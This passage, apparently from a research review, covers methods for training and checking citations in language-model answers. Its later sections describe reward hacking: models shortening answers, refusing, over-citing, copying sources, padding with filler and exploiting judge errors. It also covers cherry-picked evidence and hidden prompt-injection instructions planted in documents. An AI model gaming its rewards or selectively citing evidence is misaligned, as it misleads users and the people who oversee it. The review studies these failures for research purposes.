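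Huang and colleagues assign each reward to a particular place in the text. The model receives the precision reward at a citation's closing bracket and the recall reward at the end of the sentence, whereas WebGPT got a single score for the whole answer. They also used the rewards to select the best sentences as the model wrote, and had the model imitate the resulting answers before reinforcement learning. To see whether the detail mattered, they repeated the training with the three rewards added into one score per answer:

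| Training | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating ChatGPT | 74.8% | 68.0% | 49.7% | 45.7% |
| Then one overall reward | 74.9% | 69.4% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Then separate rewards | 77.8% | 76.3% | 60.9% | 60.2% |

Separate rewards clearly worked better, and the model outperformed ChatGPT, which had supplied its first examples. The gains were only about one point on QAMPARI, where answers are lists.

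The rewards also conflict with each other. In versions trained on one dataset at a time, removing the two citation rewards cut citation recall on ASQA from 78% to 50%. Removing the correctness reward instead of the citation rewards cut the share of correct items found on QAMPARI from 17.5% to 12.6%.

The same checker supplied the rewards and the test scores, so human annotators might not confirm some of the improvement. Huang and colleagues read 30 answers from the final model. Their percentages imply 19 citation errors, 12 of them misreadings of the cited passages. They also noticed that the model had begun to copy more from its sources, which is a safe way to pass the check because a passage always entails its own words.

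The claims did not become more accurate as their citations supported them better. On a separate set of expert questions, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51% to 66%, while an automatic measure of factual accuracy stayed at about 84%.

### Using the model's own probabilities

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, found a way to reward citations without an outside judge. Suppose a model has read a document $C$ and written a statement $r$ that cites a set of sentences $E$. If those sentences are necessary, removing them from the document should make the statement less likely. If they are sufficient, the statement should remain likely when the model sees nothing else from the document. The two measures are

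$$\text{drop}=\ln p(r\mid C)-\ln p(r\mid C\setminus E)$$

$$\text{hold}=\ln p(r\mid E)-\ln p(r\mid C)$$

where $C\setminus E$ is the document without the cited sentences. Adding them cancels the terms for the full document, so the reward is

$$\ln p(r\mid E)-\ln p(r\mid C\setminus E)$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the statement has a probability of 0.5 given the full document, 0.05 without the cited sentences and 0.4 with only those sentences. The drop is 2.30, the hold is −0.22 and the reward, their sum, is 2.08. A citation to an irrelevant sentence would get a negative reward, because the statement would be less likely given that sentence alone than given the rest of the document.

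Chuang and colleagues applied this to an 8-billion-parameter model that could already cite individual sentences. For each statement, the model generated ten sets of citations, many of them duplicates, and they used the reward to select one. They then trained the model to prefer the selected citations to its original ones, using a variant of DPO on about 2,000 documents. This training raised average citation F1 from 73.8% to 77.9%, and reranking the trained model's citations raised it to 79.1%. GPT-4o scored the citations, which makes this better evidence than a test that reuses the reward.

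The starting model had learned to cite from examples that a proprietary model helped to write. In another experiment, Chuang and colleagues replaced those examples with citations found by removing random parts of the document and measuring how much the statement's probability changed. The same method then raised F1 from 65.7% to 71.5%, so it can also improve a model that hasn't learned to cite from another model.

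The reward can also misjudge citations. If a document states a fact twice, removing one statement hardly changes the model's answer, so a good citation to that statement gets little credit for necessity. The same happens when the fact is already stored in the model's parameters. The reward also depends on how the model interprets the text, and a model that misinterprets a sentence may assign a high probability to its own false claim after processing it.

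### Rewarding a chain of evidence

The methods so far give the model its sources, but a deep research agent has to find its own by running many searches before it writes a long answer. Developers often train such agents on puzzles with a short answer that software can check, and reward them only for getting it right. An agent can then succeed by guessing or by following only a few of the clues.

*Chaining the Evidence* introduced Citation-aware Rubric Rewards in January 2026 to make agents document the whole route. Before training, a language model breaks each question into simple statements with blanks for the things the agent has to identify. Take the question "In which city was the author of the novel behind a 1982 film by the director of *Alien* born?" It might become:

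1. [Director] directed *Alien*.
2. [Director] directed [film], released in 1982.
3. [Film] is based on [novel].
4. [Author] wrote [novel].
5. [Author] was born in [city].

A judge model checks whether the agent's answer contains the name that belongs in each blank. It then fills in the names and checks whether the web pages the answer cites support each completed statement. Software then starts from the proposed answer and follows shared names from one supported statement to the next. The reward $R_r$ is the share of all the statements that the software reaches.

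Suppose the agent correctly answers "Chicago", names Ridley Scott, *Blade Runner*, *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* and Philip K. Dick, and cites pages that support every statement except the third. Starting from Chicago, the software reaches statements 5 and 4 but stops there, because without statement 3 nothing connects the novel to the film. The agent scores 2/5, even though its pages support four statements. Without this rule, an agent could earn points for a director and a film unrelated to its answer.

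The citation score is then mixed with a score for the final answer, $R_o$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise:

$$R=(1-\alpha)R_o+\alpha R_o\hat R_r$$

Here $\hat R_r$ is the citation score divided by the highest citation score among the agent's attempts at the same question, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. If the best attempt documented every statement, the Chicago answer gets $0.7+0.3\times0.4=0.82$. A wrong answer gets zero, no matter how well the agent documents it.

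The researchers first had agents with 4 and 30 billion parameters imitate 832 successful searches by GLM-4.6, a stronger model, and then trained them on 2,234 questions. The table gives the smaller agent's accuracy, averaged over four sets of difficult search questions:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3% |
| Then rewarding the final answer only | 28.7% |
| Then the full mixed reward | 36.6% |
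| Mixed reward, without checking for names | 34.3% |
| Mixed reward, without checking connections | 31.9% |
| Mixed reward, with citation credit for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

These tests let the agent work with twice as much text as it had during reinforcement learning. At the shorter length, rewarding only the final answer improved on imitation, but the agent had learned shortcuts that made poor use of the extra length. The mixed reward encouraged it to keep looking for evidence, which also helped it find the right answer. The larger agent showed the same pattern, with the mixed reward beating the answer-only reward by 6 points.

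The weight on citations, $\alpha$, has to be moderate. Average accuracy fell to 32.4% when $\alpha$ was 0.5. Giving citation credit to wrong answers was even worse, because correct answers are rare early in training and the agent can learn to support wrong answers with citations.

The agents still cited incomplete evidence. In a sample of questions with about ten statements each, the pages cited by the larger agent supported and connected an average of 4.5 statements per question after imitation training, 4.0 after answer-only training and 5.2 after training with the mixed reward.

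The judge also reads the cited pages together, so the reward doesn't depend on whether each citation sits next to the claim it supports. A reader might have to search several pages to find the evidence for one statement. The method needs questions that break down neatly into statements, which most real research requests don't.

### Rewards for whole reports

An open-ended report has no single correct answer to check. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRubric*, get around this by collecting the evidence before they write the question. A language model divides a topic into narrower and narrower subquestions and finds documents for each. It then writes a research question that covers a selection of them, along with a list of about seven criteria that a good report should meet. The criteria therefore ask for information that the agent can actually find. The reward for a report is

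$$R=0.5R_{\text{criteria}}+0.2R_{\text{format}}+0.2R_{\text{citation}}+0.1R_{\text{search}}$$

The last term grows with the number of tool calls, such as searches, up to six calls. Of the citation term, 60% depends on whether the sources support the report's claims and 40% on the form of the citations, including whether they point to real search results, how many there are and how evenly they are spread. Support for claims therefore makes up only 12% of the total reward, and the form of the citations 8%.

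The test of support is also looser than ALCE's. A judge model gives each cited claim a recall score of 1, 0.5 or 0 and a precision score of 1 or 0, and combines them in an F1 score. A partly supported claim with a relevant source gets

$$\frac{2\times0.5\times1}{0.5+1}\approx0.67$$

The judge's instructions allow two-thirds of full credit even if the source contradicts a small part of the claim. Such a claim would get no credit for recall in ALCE or under Liu and colleagues' rules. Partial credit gives a weak model something to improve on, but it also rewards claims that get a detail wrong.

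Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 200 research sessions by GPT-5.1, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, citation precision rose from 84% after imitation to 92% after reinforcement learning, and recall rose from 61% to 72%. The model's overall score, averaged over three benchmarks, rose from 60.8 to 68.3. This score matched that of DR Tulu, an earlier agent of the same size, while using about one-thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning.

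Much of this efficiency came from the criteria. Zhu and colleagues kept the questions but had a model write new criteria without the collected evidence. The average score after a shorter training run was then 63.3 or 64.8, depending on whether the model could search, compared with 67.1 for the original criteria. All versions kept the citation reward, so the experiment can't show how much that reward contributed.

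### Learning to find the paper an author cited

In *AttriCite*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) take a passage from a published computer science paper, hide its citation, and have a model search a scholarly index for the missing paper. The reward is 1 if the model selects the paper that was originally cited and 0 otherwise, so training doesn't require judging whether a source supports a claim. The model must choose one paper from its search results, so it can't increase its reward by citing more papers or inventing one.

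After training on only 350 passages, a 4-billion-parameter model chose the right paper for 59.8% of passages from the following year, up from 49.4%. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in its search results 68% of the time, up from 59%, and when it appeared, the model chose it 88% of the time, up from 84%. The model also improved by 11 points on biomedical passages, although it had trained only on computer science.

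This reward replaces a checker's judgement with one that a human author has already made. But authors sometimes cite papers that don't support their claims, and the reward would count choosing such a paper as a success. It would also count choosing a different paper as a failure, even if that paper supported the claim just as well. The paper presents its method as a way to find sources, which another system should then check. It also includes no comparison with an imitation-trained model, so the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning in particular.

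### How models game the rewards

Reinforcement learning gives a model many chances to find what a reward fails to measure. Zhu and colleagues' agent made 71,680 attempts at writing a report during training.

The easiest way for a model to score well on an automatic check is to say less. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with a reward of 1 if every factual sentence in an answer was supported and 0 otherwise. The support had to come from a document, or from general knowledge if there was no document. In early runs, one model's answers became much shorter within a few steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short answers.

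Rewarding only fully supported answers favours shorter ones. If each factual sentence is supported with probability $q$, independently of the others, an answer with $n$ such sentences earns the reward with probability $q^n$. An 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama began with about 19.4 factual sentences per answer, and 20.6% of its answers were fully supported, which implies that $q$ was about 0.92. After training, it wrote 8.6 factual sentences per answer. If $q$ had not changed, about 50% of its answers would have been fully supported, and the actual figure was 51%. This model may therefore have learned little except to write less. For the other model, Qwen3-4B, the same calculation gives 32%, but the actual figure was 41%, so its sentences probably did become more reliable.

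Wang and colleagues counter this with a reward for coverage. Two language models list the points that a good answer to each question should make, and a third merges their lists. If the answer makes $r_c$ of the $r_t$ required points, its coverage is

$$C=0.8\times\frac{r_c}{r_t}$$

Optional points can add up to 0.2, but only once the answer has made every required point. The researchers compared several combinations, where $G$ is the reward for full support and $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model:

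| Reward | Qwen: fully supported | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: factual sentences | Llama: fully supported | Llama: coverage | Llama: factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21% | 46% | 16.0 | 21% | 36% | 19.4 |
| $G$ | 41% | 33% | 11.7 | 51% | 16% | 8.6 |
| $C$ | 10% | 55% | 36.0 | 15% | 53% | 34.5 |
| $0.5G+0.5C$ | 26% | 48% | 23.0 | 50% | 46% | 17.3 |
| $0.5G+0.4C+0.1W$ | 27% | 50% | 24.9 | 38% | 46% | 17.8 |

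Rewarding coverage alone produced long answers that were rarely fully supported. Both combined rewards improved support and coverage. Wang and colleagues favour the second because it also helped both models on unrelated tasks such as creative writing. For answering questions from sources, the simpler combination looks at least as good. On the Llama model, it did almost as well as the support-only reward, with nearly three times the coverage.

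Under either combination, a fully supported answer earns at least 0.5 and any other answer at most 0.5, so an answer with an unsupported sentence cannot score higher than a fully supported one, however complete it is. Coverage separates answers that are equal on support, so when every attempt at a question contains an unsupported sentence, the model can still learn which one was more complete.

Refusing to answer is the extreme form of saying less, and it raised citation scores in Song and colleagues' tests. Rewarding correct answers discourages refusal, but it also encourages guessing when the sources are insufficient.

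A model can also cite too much. When a reward measures whether the cited pages together support the claims, extra citations can only help. Developers have mostly responded by setting limits. *Chaining the Evidence* counts at most 20 web pages per answer. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to write and answer peer reviews, penalizes more than 3.5 citations per source. In SelfCite, Chuang and colleagues rejected most sets of citations longer than 384 tokens. They also padded the shorter original citations with random nearby sentences so that the model couldn't simply learn to prefer longer ones, but its average citation still grew from 84 to 106 tokens after training.

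A precision measure discourages this more directly, but it can leave other gaps. DeepRubric's citation reward gives full marks to sentences that need no citation, such as transitions and summaries. An agent could therefore raise its average by adding filler, although the criteria for the report's content give it no reason to write only filler.

### How accurate are the checkers?

The remaining way to game a reward is to exploit the checker's mistakes. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as judges of 624 citations in a long report, after deliberately introducing errors into about 60% of the claims. One altered claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that is relevant but describes the series as an infinite sum.

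Only 18% of the citations in the report supported their claims. The eight judges' F1 scores for identifying them ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and differences this small could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but it cost about 49 times as much per judgement as GPT-OSS-120B, which was the cheapest and scored lowest. The newest judge dates from March 2026, so the best current models may do better.

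An F1 score hides the kind of mistake a judge makes. Here are two imaginary judges with the same F1 of 0.71 on a set of 115 good and 509 bad citations:

| Judge | Good citations accepted | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 75 | 40 | 20 | 90% |
| Lenient | 105 | 10 | 74 | 87% |

Training against the lenient judge would reward many more bad citations. If its mistakes were random, they would mostly slow training. But if it regularly accepted a particular kind of bad citation, such as a page on the right topic that doesn't contain the claim, the model could learn to produce more of them. Leung and colleagues found that real judges with similar F1 scores also differed substantially in how often they accepted bad citations and rejected good ones. They conclude that developers should measure this bias before using a judge for training.

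Some automatic judges are too strict. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o claims from published papers and asked it to judge citations for them. It accepted no wrong citations, but it recognized only 16% to 17% of the correct ones when working from abstracts and 36% to 38% when working from full text. Small differences in terminology could lead it to reject a correct citation. A model trained with such a judge would score best by staying close to its sources' wording, even where a paraphrase would be clearer.

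Automatic checks do much better on easier tasks. The judge in *Chaining the Evidence* agreed with human reviewers on 95% of 164 decisions about whether cited pages supported a statement. Those decisions came from ten answers, all by an agent that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They show that the judge was accurate at the start of training, but not whether it would stay accurate if an agent later learned to exploit its mistakes.

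Zhu and colleagues tested their criteria by changing three to five facts in each of 750 reports. The judge scored the original above the altered version 94% of the time, compared with 87% when the same judge used less detailed criteria written without the collected evidence. Even with the more detailed criteria, it failed to score the original higher for 46 reports.

Automatic checks can therefore do most of the scoring, but people still need to check the scores, preferably on answers from late in training. Human raters make mistakes too. An automatic judge has the advantage that it can score every attempt, but this also gives the model being trained far more opportunities to learn to exploit the judge's errors.

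### What the large companies disclose

OpenAI and Google published detailed accounts of WebGPT, LaMDA, GopherCite and Sparrow, including the instructions for raters and the formulas for the rewards, but have disclosed much less about later products. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in October 2024, it said the underlying model was a version of GPT-4o trained partly on outputs from o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model. OpenAI's February 2025 system card for its deep research agent describes reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, with another model grading the answers against known solutions or lists of criteria. This resembles the published methods, but the system card doesn't include the criteria or how much of the reward depended on citations.

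Google has likewise said that it trained its Deep Research agent with reinforcement learning for search, but it has not published the reward. Anthropic explained in June 2025 that its Research feature passes a finished report to a separate agent, which adds the citations. That explanation does not cover how Anthropic trained the models.

Academic researchers are more open than commercial developers about learning from stronger models. Huang and colleagues, *Chaining the Evidence* and DeepRubric all name the models that supplied their first examples. For commercial systems, outsiders mostly have scores. Zhu and colleagues list OpenAI's deep research agent at 77% citation precision and 43% recall on the scientific benchmark where DeepRubric's small model reached 92% and 72%. Without knowing what OpenAI rewarded, outsiders cannot tell whether its agent was worse at supporting claims or had learned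 to cite sources for fewer of them.

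## What can still be wrong when the source supports the claim?

Raters and support checkers compare a claim with the text it cites. A model can pass that comparison even if the source is false or the model has misread it. It can also cite only the evidence that favours its answer, or cite a page it didn't use to reach that answer.

### Supported answers that are false

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer incorrectly because of a common misconception. An answer is truthful if it is literally true of the real world, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raises. "I have no comment" is truthful but not informative.

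Raters judged the same GopherCite answers in two ways. In one task they saw each answer with its quotation and decided, as usual, whether it was plausible and supported. In the other they saw the answer alone, next to TruthfulQA's own lists of correct and incorrect answers, and decided whether it was truthful and informative. Nakano and colleagues had already tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA:

| System | Supported and plausible | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative |
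|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, without sources | – | 31.0% | 21.2% | 9.8% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.4% | 22.2% | 0.2% |
| WebGPT, best of 64 | – | 75% | 54% | 21% |

At least 37% of GopherCite's answers were supported and plausible but not truthful, even assuming that every truthful answer was also supported and plausible. That is more than three in five of its supported and plausible answers. Learning to quote sources also barely helped GopherCite here. It gave truthful and informative answers about as often as plain Gopher, and it was truthful less often overall because it hardly ever avoided a question.

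When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that mentions the drink's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a plot summary of *Fahrenheit 451*. Neither page is wrong, but the model treated an advertisement and a novel as descriptions of the real world. The raters' comments suggest that they noticed this and passed the answers anyway, although they had been told to fail any answer they knew to be false. Menick and colleagues note that the training data had not covered such cases.

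The quotation requirement also makes the true answer harder to support. Many pages repeat Red Bull's slogan, but hardly anyone has written that the drink doesn't make people grow wings. Because GopherCite must support every claim with a quotation, it can find good evidence for the false answer but none for the true one. This gives the false answer an advantage when the reward model ranks the candidates. GopherCite did better when asked what percentage of the brain people use. It correctly answered "all of it" because it could quote an article debunking the myth that we use only 10%. A system that must quote can therefore correct misconceptions famous enough to have been debunked in print, but it struggles with facts too obvious for anyone to state. Menick and colleagues suggest letting the model use common-sense arguments as well.

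WebGPT did much better, possibly for several reasons. Nakano and colleagues credit its preference for reliable sources, which came partly from Bing's filtering and partly from their instructions to the people who wrote and compared answers. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned, and its raters couldn't see the web address. WebGPT could also include common knowledge without a source. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it said that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you, which is true and doesn't need a source.

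Part of the gap in truthfulness comes from uninformative answers, which made up 21% of WebGPT's total. The researchers cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and removed unfinished sentences, which accidentally left about 3% of the answers blank, and blank answers count as truthful. But WebGPT is 32 points ahead on answers that are both truthful and informative. The two systems also had different base models and raters, so we can't tell from the results how much of this lead came from better sources or from a less rigid format.

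WebGPT also sometimes used unreliable sources. Asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues suspect that the Reddit questions used in training rarely led the model to such pages, and they suggest training on questions chosen to lead it there. Its other false statements were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining its sources, which a careful support check should catch.

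### How credible are the sources that chatbots cite?

Current chatbots, like the older WebGPT and GopherCite, have to choose which pages to trust. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, using 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 on each of five topics: health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine, and local issues. They put each claim to each assistant in six ways, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from a user who already believed it. They then looked up the cited websites' ratings on Media Bias/Fact Check and left out any site without one.

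| Assistant | Sources per conversation | Credible | Not credible | Conversations citing a disinformation source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

The remaining sources, such as social media, were of mixed credibility. Although only 2% of sources were bad, GPT-5 cited so many pages that about one conversation in seven included disinformation. Citing more sources raises the chance of including a bad one, even though it can look more thorough.

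GPT-4o did worst on the war in Ukraine, where 4.6% of its sources were not credible. Across all four assistants, Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 citations of disinformation on this topic, roughly three quarters of them to outlets tied to Russian propaganda. Propagandists may be flooding the web with these pages so that AI systems will retrieve them. The user's attitude mattered less than the topic. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 1.8% for users checking a claim and 2.7% for users who believed it, and the margins of error overlap.

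In 58 of 600 conversations, GPT-5 spent extra time reasoning before it answered. In those conversations, 86% of its sources were credible, compared with 70% in the others. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the system selected which conversations got extra reasoning, so the questions may have differed too.

Vykopal and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the cited pages supported each factual claim. Non-credible sources supported at most 1.4% of any assistant's claims. But in Qwen Chat's replies that cited at least one non-credible source, such sources supported about 60% of the factual claims.

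All these percentages depend on who rates the websites. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from a different company, NewsGuard, to assess the sources that OpenAI's search models cited when checking American political claims. Nearly 99% counted as generally credible, compared with Vykopal and colleagues' figure of 73% for GPT-4o on American politics. Both companies also rate whole websites, and a reputable newspaper can still publish a false article.

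### Does curated evidence solve the problem?

DeVerna and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether better evidence makes chatbots better fact-checkers. They gave 15 models from 2024 and 2025 more than 6,000 claims that the American organization PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and asked the models to predict each rating. They scored the models by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the six ratings so that each rating counts equally.

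*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that models without search or extra reasoning scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave the models the best matches for each claim, which raised scores by an average of 233%. GPT-4o did best, improving from 0.27 to 0.90.

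That article doesn't mention that each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which was the answer the models had to predict. The right summary was among the top three for 96% of claims, so a model could do very well by finding it and copying the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by their access to the right information rather than by how they reason about it. Their experiment shows that models can use a fact-checker's conclusion when they have it, but showing that they can weigh good evidence for themselves would require summaries without the verdicts.

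Ordinary web search also helped more than the headline result suggests, at least for OpenAI's models. It raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, compared with 0.63 for the curated summaries. With search, 46% of GPT-4o's fact-checks linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim. Google's models scored lower with search than without it, and the search versions hardly ever cited a page.

A curated collection works best for claims that someone reliable has already checked. Menick and colleagues considered limiting GopherCite to a list of trusted sources, but pointed out that even Wikipedia contains errors and that no list would cover everything people ask about.

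### Choosing the evidence that convinces

An accurate source can still mislead if the model leaves out other sources. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their training encourages WebGPT to cherry-pick, because it rewards references that raters find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence.

Suppose that a drug has no effect, and that 20 studies have tested it, each with a 5% chance of finding an effect by accident. The chance that at least one of them finds an effect is

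$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

A model that searches widely will then often find a real study supporting the claim that the drug works. It can quote the study exactly, and a rater who sees only that quotation has good reason to approve. Citation precision and recall would both be perfect. Reranking makes this more likely, since the system might write 64 answers from different pages and show the most convincing one.

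Raters see only the passages the model supplies, which makes their ratings inexpensive and consistent but also lets the model cherry-pick evidence. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this problem in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. They expect cherry-picking to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. Menick and colleagues add that a model may present one side of a dispute as settled, or a majority opinion as a fact.

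### Debate as a remedy

Both teams suggest debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Irving later helped develop GopherCite. In debate, one model argues for an answer, and a second model is rewarded for convincing a judge that the answer is wrong. In the drug example, the second model would look for the studies that found no effect and quote them. The first model would then be less likely to earn a reward by quoting only the favourable study, and might do better by describing the results as a whole. This works only if the contrary evidence is available and the judge can tell which side has the better case.

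*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate with human judges and sourced arguments. The judges first recorded whether they thought a claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then questioned two copies of GPT-4o, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Others questioned a single GPT-4o adviser over three rounds. The AI had relevant sources to cite in both setups, so debate differed by adding an opponent. In the study, debate helped people assess the claims.

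The effect of debate seems to depend on who is judging, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) indicates. Some of the paper's AI judges started with an assigned belief about the topic and were told to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. They also discussed the case with other judges over three rounds.

That result weakens the case for using debate as an automatic reward. Training requires far more judgements than people can make, so developers would want a cheap model as the judge, but those seem to be the models that debate doesn't help. The 2025 study also used GPT-4o without training it to win debates. It therefore supports debate as an aid to people judging an answer, but doesn't show that training against an opponent would make a model choose its evidence more fairly.

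### Claims that no short quotation can establish

Some true claims have no passage that states them. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". To support this with quotations, a model would have to cite the occupations of every president. Debate is easier because an opponent needs only one counterexample to refute the claim. If an opponent with a strong incentive and a good search engine can't name a president who did AI research, the judge can reasonably accept that there wasn't one. This inference depends on how well the opponent searched, so it is safer for presidents, whose lives are well documented, than for side effects of a new drug.

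Debate doesn't help in the same way with statistics. Another of their example claims is that less than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". An opponent could produce a hundred plant articles that contain the word without refuting this. Someone has to count the articles or take a sample. If 50 out of 1,000 randomly chosen articles contained the word, the true share would almost certainly be far below 30%. But the reader would have to trust that the sample was random, and no quotation from the articles could establish that. The evidence would have to be a record of the procedure, such as a program that the reader could rerun.

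Other claims follow from several sources together, but GopherCite's format allows only one quotation and no explanation of how the claim follows from it. A model trained to quote will tend to make claims that somebody has already stated in a sentence or two.

### Did the answer come from the cited passage?

A citation can also point to a true and representative source that the model didn't use. Wallat and colleagues propose two checks. If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the cited passage should change the answer or lead the model to rely on something else, and adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not change which passage the model cites.

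They ran the second check on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere had trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model received a question and five passages, and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. Khan and Bhuyan's later experiment, with the planted words about Heath Ledger, was a version of this test on a smaller model. The table shows how often each model cited the altered passage, using questions from the same collection:

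| Passage that received the planted words | Command R+ | Khan and Bhuyan's model | Khan and Bhuyan's model, nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated document | 12% | 11% | 0% |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 57% | 14% | 0% |
| Already cited for something else | 55% | 13% | 0% |

Wallat and colleagues didn't run the test without planted words, so they couldn't tell how often the model would have cited those passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan added this control, which matters most in the last row because the model was already citing those passages. Their model cited the altered passage 84% of the time, counting citations anywhere in the new answer and not just for the planted claim. But it cited the same passage 100% of the time when they planted nothing, so the 84% doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations. For unrelated passages, the control made almost no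 difference, so Command R+'s 12% is probably an effect of the planted words.

Citing the altered passage could also be a clumsy way of following the prompt. Khan and Bhuyan told the model to use only the passages, and the altered one does contain part of the claim once the researchers have planted the words. They note that reading a sample of the cases would show how often this explanation fits, but they had not done so.

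### Looking inside the model

An alternative is to study what leads the model to cite. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) did this with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and gave it either a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") or an irrelevant one. They told the model to cite the document only if it used the document.

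They then used activation patching. As a model reads, it computes a set of numbers, called activations, for each token. The researchers copied some of these from the run with the relevant document into the run with the irrelevant one, and measured how much more the model now favoured an opening citation bracket over a full stop. If $d$ is the difference between the model's scores for those two tokens, the effect of a patch is

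$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}}-d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the citation, and 0 means that it did nothing.

The model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. Patching the activations for "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was worded identically in both runs. The model's internal representation of its answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They could also control citing mostly separately from answering. Strengthening the components involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of the citations the model had failed to give for relevant documents, with almost no effect on its answers.

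This fits the experiments with planted words, since a few such words would easily fool a model that chooses citations by matching names. But the evidence comes from one small model and questions about single facts. On questions that need several documents, the unmodified model cited exactly the right set only 0.1% of the time, and strengthening the same components raised this to 2.4%. A mechanism for matching one name may not explain much about how larger models cite sources in a long report.

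### ContextCite: removing parts of the context

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ignore the model's own citations and measure which text it used. They distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds text that caused the model to make it. Their method finds the second kind:

1. Split the documents in the model's input into sentences.
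2. Remove a random selection of the sentences, and record the probability that the model would still write the same statement. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
3. Fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from the sentences that remain.

With $p$ as the probability, and $v_i$ equal to 1 if sentence $i$ remains and 0 if not, the formula is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 trials can be enough even for a text of 98 sentences.

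MIT's *Citation tool offers a new approach to trustworthy AI-generated content* (2024) uses the example of a model that is given a Wikipedia article and states that cacti have spines as a defence against herbivores. If the model relied on the article's sentence about spines protecting against herbivores, removing that sentence makes the statement much less likely. If the model drew the fact from its training instead, removing sentences makes little difference, so none of them gets a high score.

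Removing sentences at random also works when two of them state the same fact. About a quarter of the trials remove both, so both can get credit. Chuang and colleagues' later SelfCite reward can misjudge this case.

ContextCite is also useful for finding misreadings. Suppose someone asks how many parameters GPT-4o has, and the model finds an article that gives a figure of one trillion for GPT-4, an older model. The model then wrongly reports that figure for GPT-4o. A search for supporting text would find nothing, but ContextCite would point to the sentence about GPT-4, and the reader could see the mistake.

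Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a related use of ContextCite on 2,000 questions. They showed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the sentences ContextCite scored highest for one of the model's own answers and asked whether the answer was correct. The model judged correctness substantially better with these sentences than with all the text. They also hid instructions in the documents to hijack the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

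ContextCite needs dozens of extra model runs for each statement and access to the model's probabilities, so developers can use it more easily than readers can. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the ones around it. And a high score shows only that a sentence influenced the statement, as the GPT-4 example shows. Establishing that a citation is faithful and also supports its claim therefore requires both ContextCite and a support check.

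### Citing training data from memory

When a model answers from its parameters, the honest citation would be to its training data. Researchers have had limited success with such citations. Wallat and colleagues mention work by Orion Weller and others, who found that prompts using the phrase "according to" make models quote more of their pre-training text. They measured this with the QUIP-Score, which counts how many short sequences of words in an answer also occur in that text.

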